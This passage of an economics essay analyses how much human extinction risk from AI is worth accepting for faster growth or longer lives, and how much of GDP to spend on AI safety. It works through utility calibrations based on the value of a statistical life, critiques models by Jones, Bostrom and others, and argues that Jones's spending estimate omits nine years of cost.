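| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, and the result held in all three groups without a special interest in the subject. The other versions suggest that people concentrate on the victims and don't think much about the future unless someone mentions it. (The result for sterility in the American sample could be due to chance.)

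The majority answer is weaker evidence against giving extinction extra weight than it looks. If every death counts equally, the first 80% of deaths are four times as bad as the last 20%. Someone who thinks extinction is 1.5 times as bad as the sum of its deaths would still choose the first difference, because 1.5 − 0.8 is 0.7, which is less than 0.8. The second difference is larger only if extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as the sum of its deaths. Jones's example with future generations triples the loss, which is above that threshold if humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe. Most people who answer the basic version of the question therefore seem to put less weight on the future than he does in that example.

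In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) followed up with surveys in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of respondents said extinction within a century would be bad, and 6.5% to 9% said it would be good. Americans ranked preventing it below improving healthcare, education, and law and order, but above preventing car crashes. The median American put the probability of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

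People don't reach these answers by multiplying probabilities by deaths. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no higher priority relative to other problems. These answers are too unstable to set a multiplier for extinction, but they do show that the standard equivalence doesn't obviously describe what people believe.

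### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

Parfit thought that extinction would be much worse than the sum of its deaths because it would also destroy the future. A war that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants might live for thousands of generations. The argument is strongest if creating happy people makes the world better. When one of Schubert and colleagues' surveys asked about this, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

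People who reject that premise can hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths. Someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything, so the sum of the deaths already includes everyone whom extinction harms. Growiec and Prettner raise a related possibility, that the past is valuable only for what it offers people alive today, and that present people's expectations already include the value of the future. This view suits the calibration best because it needs only the values that people reveal when they protect themselves, but it requires ignoring what they want for their descendants.

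Extinction could also be less bad than a partial catastrophe with the same expected number of deaths, because partial catastrophes leave survivors to suffer. If 80% of humanity died, the remaining 1.6 billion people would be grieving in a ruined economy. Coleman and colleagues explain that some ethical theories count extinction as bad only insofar as it causes suffering. On these theories, a sudden and painless end might be better than a long famine. Their respondents thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. A theory that counts only suffering also conflicts with the calibration, because it doesn't treat a painless death as a loss, while the model counts the lost years of life however a person dies.

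## Computing the extinction risk worth accepting for AI growth

If extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths it causes, we can use the calibrated utility function to compute how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Jones does this with two models. In the first, a society chooses how many years to use a dangerous AI. In the second, it decides once whether to adopt the AI.

### Choosing when to stop

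In the first model, each year of using AI raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Nothing else makes the economy grow. Society picks the number of years, T, and for simplicity all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately. Expected utility is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

Using the AI a little longer adds g × u′(c)c to flow utility and puts δ × u(c) at risk. Dividing both by u′(c)c shows that another year is worthwhile as long as

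δ × v(c) ≤ g

With v = 6, growth g of 10% and an annual extinction risk δ of 1%, another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, while the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. But v rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 here.

With logarithmic utility, v is 6 + log c, so consumption must grow 55-fold for v to reach 10. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. Society therefore uses the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction.

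If the annual risk is 2%, people should stop using AI when v reaches 5. The average American is already at v = 6, so society should never start. Jones emphasizes how much the answer depends on the annual risk, and admits that he made up both the 1% and the 2%. The answer is just as sensitive to v, for which there is at least some evidence. At v = 4.5 and γ = 1, with the same 2% risk, society should use AI for five years and accept a 9.5% chance of extinction.

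| v today | γ | Years of use, 1% annual risk | Total extinction risk | Years of use, 2% annual risk | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 70 | 50% | 20 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.1 | 9.6% | 4.1 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.3% | 2.3 | 4.4% |
| 4.5 | 1 | 55 | 42% | 5 | 9.5% |
| 4.5 | 2 | 6.9 | 6.7% | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.6% | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 40 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 0 | 0 |
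| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |

At 10% growth, the highest annual extinction risk that justifies using AI at all is 10%/v, or 2.2% for v = 4.5 and 1.7% for v = 6. This threshold doesn't depend on the curvature γ, which determines how long to keep using AI.

In the logarithmic case, making the AI safer raises the total extinction risk that society should accept, because the AI becomes worth using for much longer. With v = 6 and an annual risk of 0.5%, society should use the AI for 140 years, which carries a 50% chance of extinction. As the annual risk approaches zero, the acceptable total approaches 63%. With γ = 2, it never exceeds about 5.4%, because further growth soon adds little utility.

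### Deciding once

The second model doesn't need an annual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, but there is a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at the start. Adoption is worthwhile if δ is below the risk cutoff

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI)

For γ = 2 and a combined discount rate of 2%, welfare without AI is 50ū − 25, as in the lifetime version of the calibration. With AI, the 25 shrinks to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3. The intercept is v + 1, so

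δ* = 16.7/(50v + 41.7)

At v = 6, this gives 4.9%. In the logarithmic case, the same steps give δ* = 200/(50v + 250), which is 36% at v = 6. The table keeps Jones's other parameters and adds γ = 1.5, roughly the highest curvature compatible with the history of the VSL.

| Curvature γ | v = 3 | v = 4.5 | v = 6 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 36% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 13% | 10% | 6.7% |
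| 2 | 8.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The numerator of each fraction is the gain from faster growth, measured in years of today's consumption. It is 200 years for γ = 1, 16.7 for γ = 2 and 6.1 for γ = 3, and it doesn't depend on v. The denominator is everything people would lose if the AI killed them, and it rises with v.

This is why the effect of v depends on γ. With logarithmic utility and v = 6, growth accounts for 250 of the 550 years at stake, so changing v changes only part of the total. With γ = 2, nearly everything at stake comes from simply being alive. Raising v from 3 to 10 therefore lowers the cutoff by a bit less than half for γ = 1 but by almost two-thirds for γ = 2. Moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 divides the cutoff by about 6 at v = 3 and by about 9 at v = 10. Someone who overestimates both v and γ will therefore set the cutoff far too low.

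If γ = 2, choosing v = 4.5 instead of v = 6 moves the cutoff by less than two percentage points. That choice depends on the consumption data and on how long people in the model live. The choice of γ matters much more. As an extreme case, take the income elasticity of 1 that government agencies use for the VSL, which is harmless when they update it for a few years of ordinary growth but reckless here. For v to stay at 6 however rich people became, γ would have to be 5/6, and the cutoff would be 80%. In the first model, people would then keep using any AI with an annual risk below 1.7% until they went extinct.

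### Infinite consumption

Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately. If γ is above 1 and people live no longer than before, the cutoff is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the combined discount rate. The first fraction is the share of the maximum flow utility, ū, that people don't already have, which is one-seventh with γ = 2 and v = 6. The second fraction allows for ordinary growth, which would eventually have closed the same gap. It is one-half with growth of 2% and a discount rate of 2%. Multiplying the two gives 7.1%, not much more than the 4.9% for growth of 10%.

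The cutoff falls as v rises because extinction would destroy more utility, while even infinite consumption would add only 1/(γ−1) to today's flow utility. For γ = 2, the cutoff is 12.5% at v = 3 and 4.5% at v = 10. For γ = 3 and v = 6, it is 2.6%.

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and considers it consistent with the economic literature's focus on γ > 1. But disliking the answer for infinite consumption is a weak reason to reject logarithmic utility for ordinary growth. How quickly utility approaches a limit also matters more than whether it has one. With γ = 1.01, utility has a limit, but the cutoff is still 93%. Getting halfway from today's utility to that limit would take about 10^30 times today's consumption, compared with twice today's consumption when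 γ = 2.

### If AI also helps people live longer

An AI that could speed up growth this much might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, γ = 2 and v = 6, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Most of the jump comes from lower mortality. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would be 26%. Even cutting the death rate by a tenth, with no extra growth, would justify a 5.2% risk of extinction, which is slightly higher than the risk justified by a fivefold increase in the growth rate.

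| Curvature γ | v = 3 | v = 4.5 | v = 6 | v = 10 | Limit as v rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 63% | 59% | 51% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 36% | 34% | 31% | 25% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% | 29% | 28% | 25% |
| 3 | 28% | 27% | 27% | 26% | 25% |

The cutoff no longer falls toward zero as v rises, because the extra years have the same ū as the years at risk. A higher v increases the loss from extinction and the gain from longer lives in the same proportion, so once v is very large, only the number of years matters. At a combined rate of 2%, a person's future is equivalent to 50 years at full value. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises this to 66.7 years, so it is worth accepting an extinction risk of up to 25%, at which the expected total is still 50 years.

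The 25% depends on the unrealistic lifespans in the model. Someone with 40 years left, discounted at 1%, has 33 effective years. Doubling her remaining life to 80 years would give her 55, so she would accept a risk of up to 40%. But this calculation assumes that the added years are as good as the current ones. The low value that older Americans seem to put on a year of life would count against that assumption, unless the AI also kept people healthy.

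Putting more weight on the future lowers the cutoff if AI doesn't reduce mortality, but raises it if AI halves mortality. In the first case, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones lowers the combined discount rate from 2% to 0.55%. At a rate of zero, the cutoff is also zero, because an infinite future is at stake. In the second case, the same change from 2% to 0.55% raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate further, to 0.05%, so the future with AI is equivalent to 2,000 undiscounted years, compared with 182 without it.

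That second result relies on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality permanently raises population growth, and his planner counts the additional people. He argues that this isn't important, using an example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%. So longer lives alone can justify a large gamble, but the increase from 50% to 91%, which is also large, requires faster population growth.

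(The direction also depends on γ. For 10% growth with no change in mortality, lowering the combined rate from 2% to 1% reduces the cutoff from 4.9% to 3.5% if γ = 2 but raises it from 36% to 50% if utility is logarithmic. Patient people care more about surviving and more about distant growth, and with logarithmic utility the growth wins.)

### Why rich and poor people disagree

Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on AI, and we can see how much more by applying the second model to people at different levels of consumption. For the table, we assume that everyone has the same utility function, with v = 6 at $40,000, and that AI raises each person's growth from 2% to 10% without affecting mortality.

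| Annual consumption | v, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 1 | v, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 4.4 | 43% | 0.4 | 27% |
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 39% | 2.5 | 10% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 36% | 6 | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 34% | 13 | 2.4% |
| $200,000 | 7.6 | 32% | 34 | 1.0% |

With logarithmic utility the disagreement is mild, but with γ = 2 the poorest person in the table would accept 27 times as much risk as the richest. Part of this gap comes from the function's defect at low consumption. The VSL evidence doesn't support such a steep gradient. Comparisons of people within a country mostly suggest that v is lower for the rich, which would make them slightly more willing to accept the risk.

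The cutoff also depends on the assumption that everyone gains equally. Suppose the person on $8,000 lives in a country that would grow by 5% a year without AI. Her cutoff with γ = 2 falls from 27% to about 10%, because she can expect to get much richer anyway. If the profits from AI go to AI companies' shareholders, she may gain nothing, in which case she should accept no risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably choose the cutoff for everyone, and that, judging by their careers, they have exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. Most of them are rich, so the calibrated utility function would predict that they are more averse to it than most people.

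### A model calibrated without the VSL

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches much more cautious conclusions than Jones. Its baseline assumes γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate, and growth of 1.75% without AI and 30% with it. Under these assumptions, a planner should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If AI is certain to cause extinction but only after a delay, the planner should go ahead only if the delay is at least 196 years.

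The difference comes mainly from the value of being alive. The paper doesn't use the VSL, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level at which it sets utility to zero. We would get this ratio by entering American consumption in dollars and treating one dollar a year as subsistence.

Such a low minimum does little harm with logarithmic utility, where it implies v = 11. But with γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, which is a VSL of around $700 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left. With γ = 2, v is about 47,000 and the same person's VSL is $75 billion. People's spending on safety implies a far lower VSL than either of these.

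Setting v = 6 in the baseline and changing nothing else raises the cutoff for immediate extinction from 0.28% to 16% and moves the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from 196 years away to 63. With γ = 2, the same change raises the cutoff from about 0.001% to 8%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* describes its results as robust to a wide variety of parameters, and it varies γ, the discount rate, and the growth rate over wide ranges. But it keeps the subsistence level fixed, so its tables don't show how much the results depend on that level. Calibrating to the VSL raises the cutoff from 0.28% to 16%, which overturns the finding that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no risk. Some case for caution remains, because 16% is still lower than some experts' estimates of the danger.

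### Counting only years of life

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches the other extreme. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and measures their gains and losses in quality-adjusted years of life. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

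Bostrom's cutoff is closely related to Jones's limit of 25%. Both compare years of life with and without AI and ignore consumption. Bostrom's number is much higher because he assumes a far larger medical improvement and, in this first version, doesn't discount. If the improvement added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3% a year, it would be 44%.

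The VSL can't settle whether a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one, because nobody has ever been able to buy a 1,400-year life. If the value of a life rose with the square root of its length, the cutoff would be 83% rather than 97%. In these models, a 97% risk of extinction is no worse than killing 97 out of every 100 people at random so that the other three can live for 1,400 years. Many people who would like to live longer would refuse that trade, and Bostrom's simple condition covers only life expectancy, which isn't all that matters about the choice.

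He also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as it is now. If γ = 2, higher consumption can't double flow utility, because it can raise it only from 6 to 7. With logarithmic utility, doubling it would take about 400 times today's consumption. So anyone who accepts the calibration and expects life to become twice as good must think that most of the improvement will come from better health or something else that money can't currently buy.

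### Whether stopping is safe

Jones's models compare a dangerous AI with a world in which humanity can't go extinct. Bostrom objects that this makes AI look like Russian roulette, when it is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Even without AI, about 170,000 people die every day, and other technologies threaten everyone.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops the second part of this objection. Suppose existing technology carries some risk of catastrophe every year. If progress stopped, the risk would continue at the same rate forever, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving for a century but only a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years. Going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs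 again.

Progress can eventually reduce this danger because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, v rises with income, as it does in the calibrated function, so the annual risk first rises and then falls. They use γ = 1.5 and value a life-year at four times consumption, adjusting a US estimate of about five downward to account for poorer countries. With a current risk of about 0.1% a year, they find a 65% chance that humanity survives in the long run. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

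Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility, the planner reduces the risk too slowly, and a catastrophe eventually happens. So the same curvature that makes people in Jones's model unwilling to gamble on AI also allows growth to lead to safety here.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize the existing literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers the total risk, so there is no tradeoff between consumption and safety.

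We can add their concern to Jones's second model by giving the world without AI a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. If a successful AI would remove this danger, the cutoff with γ = 2 and v = 6 rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. If the danger would remain, the cutoff rises only to 5.0%. The existing danger is therefore a reason to accept more AI risk only to the extent that AI would reduce that danger.

*The Economics of p(doom)* doubts that AI would reduce the background risk of extinction. AI could design vaccines and enforce disarmament, but it could also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier. The paper also considers the background risk several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from misaligned AI. If so, even eliminating the background risk wouldn't justify accepting much risk from AI.

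Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is also weaker when the danger comes from introducing a technology, as with Jones's one-time risk, rather than from living with it. If building superintelligence is a single dangerous experiment, doing it sooner only changes when the danger occurs, and never doing it avoids the danger.

### Waiting for a safer AI

A risk below the cutoff justifies adopting AI now only if the alternative is never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while researchers make the AI safer. In his second model, with γ = 2, v = 6 and a current risk of 4%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points, because people miss out on the medical benefits while they wait.

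Both thresholds are low. A society that accepts a 4% extinction risk because it is below the 4.9% cutoff could be making a serious mistake, even if the calibration is exactly right.

Bostrom is more impatient because he expects people to gain so many years. He usually finds a best delay of a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Launching early is favored both when safety progress is very fast, because the AI is soon safe enough, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting lengthens the best delay in his basic model, since it reduces the value of living for centuries.

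*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies delay without putting any value on survival. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and building stronger models. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. Doing safety research first lowers this chance to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Slower development also carries risk in this model, because existing systems stay in use longer before the final one arrives.

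Gan reports the risk and the lost services without converting one into the other. If losing control is as bad as everyone dying, the conversion would hardly matter here, because the reduction in risk is worth far more than the lost services. For an average American with v = 6 and 40 years left, lowering the risk from 75% to 8% is worth about 160 units of utility. Losing 13% of her total consumption for five years, which is far more than her share of the lost AI services, would lower her utility by less than one unit if γ = 2. Even with v = 1, the benefit would be more than 30 times the loss.

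## Computing what to pay to reduce the risk of extinction

Even if nobody can stop AI from arriving, a society can still pay to make it less dangerous. The quickest way to estimate what this is worth is to multiply the VSL by the reduction in risk. With a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000.

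Americans couldn't pay that in one year, because they would have nothing left to live on. The calibrated utility function gives an amount they could pay. If the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption, a 1% risk of losing it lowers her expected utility by 1.8 units. With γ = 2, cutting one year's consumption from 1 to c lowers her utility by 1/c − 1. These losses are equal when c is 0.36, so she would give up 64% of a year's consumption, or about $36,000. If she could spread the payment over ten years, she would give up about 15% a year, or $85,000 in total.

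| VSL | From one year, γ = 1 | From one year, γ = 2 | Each year for ten years, γ = 1 | Each year for ten years, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 59% | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| $10 million | 83% | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| $15 million | 93% | 73% | 24% | 21% |

Once people spread the payments, the curvature γ hardly matters and the VSL matters a lot. The reverse was true for the risk cutoff. Growth of 10% a year raises consumption far above today's level, where γ matters most, while a safety budget of this size changes consumption only a little.

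These figures are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

### Jones's decision problem

Jones models this with a representative person who earns y over a period of T years and spends x of it on safety. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x). If they survive, she gets the rest of her lifetime utility, V, discounted by a factor β. She chooses x to maximize

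u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much utility now as it adds by improving her chance of survival:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

If s is the share of income she spends on safety, this rearranges to

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of her life in units of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01, 1% and 180 as cautious values, and their product is 1.8%.

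Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so the full model needs a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one-half, γ is 2, and the danger arrives in ten years. So no amount of money can bring the risk below 0.5%, and spending a year's GDP (about $31 trillion) would lower it from 1% to 0.75%. Because of the ten-year wait, the value of a life falls from 180 years of consumption to about 120. Nobody has data on φ or ξ, and Jones varies both widely.

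### His results

The table gives the best share of GDP to spend on safety every year until the danger arrives.

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
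| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Halving the VSL has the same effect as halving the risk, because only their product matters. Better safety technology can lower the best budget, because less spending is then enough to eliminate most of the removable risk.

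Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Including one future generation raised the average to 18.4%. Allowing risks of up to 10% instead raised it to 20.7%.

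Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where WTP is the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the main conclusion that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Its abstract differs mainly in placing the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. In Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, average optimal spending was still just over 8% of GDP, and optimal spending was zero in about a third of the simulations.

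### Nine missing years of cost

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With a life valued at about 120 years of consumption, that reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth 0.4 years, so people would be paying almost four times what it is worth. The spending also exceeds the 0.6 years that, by Jones's figures, people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk.

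The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. Jones's formula treats the ten years as a single period and uses all ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls. But it measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so people bear the cost of only one of those years. A life worth 120 years of consumption is worth 12 when the unit is ten years' consumption.

With the full cost included, spending nothing is best roughly when ξ × WTP < 1. In the baseline, this product is about 0.3. Without the approximation the figure is 0.42, meaning that the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is 4.9%. The best budget would be zero in roughly 85% of the simulations instead of 33%, or in about half if the risk can be as high as 10%.

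Leaving out nine-tenths of the cost has the same effect on the answer as multiplying the risk by ten, so Jones's percentages are correct for a risk ten times as large. For example, 15.8% is the right budget for a 10% risk. The next table uses his baseline assumptions with all ten years of cost.

| Extinction risk within ten years | VSL of $5 million | VSL of $10 million | VSL of $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
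| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 15.8% | 20.2% |

With a VSL of $10 million, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones assumes a risk of 1% to be conservative, so at this VSL spending is not worthwhile. But he also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those numbers and thinks the danger will come within a decade should still want to spend about 8% to 16% of GDP.

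Other forecasters give much lower estimates. According to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, forecasters with strong track records put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, while experts in the field put it at 1.1% and 3%. At a risk of 0.03%, optimal spending under Jones's formula is zero, even with the missing years of cost.

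### What the first dollars buy

The conclusion that nothing should be spent at a 1% risk depends on a pessimistic assumption about how effective the spending is. In Jones's baseline, spending the first $310 billion (1% of a year's GDP) lowers the risk of extinction by 0.0035 percentage points, or 1 in 29,000. The spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 11,000.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that their projects against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost about $400 billion over ten years and reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Per dollar, that is more than 20 times the reduction in Jones's baseline, although their estimate includes catastrophes that leave some survivors.

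Shulman and Thornley then apply standard cost-benefit analysis with assumptions that favor doing nothing. A reduction of 0.1 points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range DOT was using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the whole cost now and gets the benefits only in ten years, and they discount at 7% a year. This reduces the benefits to $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

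Most of the $320 billion in listed costs is for biodefense and a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion over the decade, while Jones recommends spending at least $310 billion a year. So their analysis supports spending on AI safety, but not 1% of GDP. By the same cautious method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

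Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 percentage points by appealing to plausibility. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Jones's ξ has no better support, and the two assumptions give opposite answers when the risk is 1%.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that what to invest in is much less clear for AI than it was for Covid. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops, so a society can't choose its safety budget separately from its use of AI. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

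Gans may be too pessimistic about research. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund work on making powerful systems do what their designers intend and on understanding what happens inside them. This work needn't slow anything down. But if Gans is right, safety means giving up growth and getting medical advances later. The earlier calculation for waiting is then the better guide, and it found that a fairly small reduction in the risk justified a year's delay.

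Lashkari also asks whether people should plan for the worst case when they don't know the probabilities. Doing so doesn't necessarily favor spending more, because the worst case could be one in which the danger is high and nothing reduces it. A planner who prepares only for that case has no reason to spend anything on safety.

### The comparison with Covid

Jones begins his argument with the pandemic. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, so a similar loss might be acceptable to prevent an AI catastrophe that is at least as likely to kill them.

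This comparison uses the wrong risk. The 0.3% died even though people stayed home, and the relevant risk is the additional share who would have died if they hadn't. Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If staying home cost that much and prevented another 0.3% from dying, the implied VSL is about $1.1 million. If it prevented another 0.1% from dying, the implied VSL is about $3.4 million. Neither figure supports a calibration at $10 million. Part of the loss was also involuntary, since restaurant workers didn't choose to lose their customers. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the optimal amount.

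A better comparison is with the same kind of model applied to Covid. In 2020, Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow assumed that the disease would kill 0.44% of Americans and calculated that society would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid it. That comes to about 64 years of consumption per death, compared with the 180 that Jones uses for AI. A lower number makes sense for Covid because it mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, while an AI catastrophe would also kill the young.

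### Airbags and AI safety

The economist Justin Wolfers has been making the case for this kind of spending to a wider public since September 2026. In *Behind Every Number is a Person*, Wolfers (2026) explains that Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives, a benefit of $50 billion at $10 million per life. Drivers pay for airbags even though few expect to need one. He thinks the country should treat AI the same way, and cites Jones in support of spending 1% of GDP a year, or more than $300 billion.

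By the same arithmetic, spending $310 billion a year has to save 31,000 lives a year in expectation to be worthwhile. If a danger would kill all 340 million Americans, each year's spending has to lower its probability by 1 in 11,000. That sounds achievable, though we can't check it by counting crashes and survivors, as we can with airbags. The airbag analogy shows that paying for protection against an unlikely disaster is normal, but it doesn't show whether this protection works.

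In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), Wolfers answers the worry that safety rules would endanger investments in AI. He is willing to see investors lose trillions of dollars because he puts the stakes at quadrillions or quintillions. The quadrillions follow from the VSL. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. At the OECD's worldwide figure of $2.7 million, the lives of everyone on Earth are worth about $22 quadrillion. Reaching quintillions would require counting either a very large number of future people or enormous gains from AI.

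Comparing totals this way can mislead, though. A $1 trillion loss is small next to $3.4 quadrillion, but it is worth accepting only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.03 percentage points.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

If governments want to save lives, they could save far more by spending the money elsewhere. A commenter on the post about the XPT forecasts notes that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, saves a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of a VSL of $10 million. American airbags, at $1.2 million per life saved, also look wasteful by this standard.

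The VSL measures what people would pay to protect themselves, so a government that spends its citizens' taxes on their own safety can use it without claiming to save as many lives as possible. A donor who wants to help people anywhere should instead compare AI safety with bed nets. AI safety could still be worth funding by that standard. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would save 80 million lives in expectation, which at $5,000 each would justify spending up to $400 billion in total, but not Jones's budget of at least $310 billion every year for a decade.

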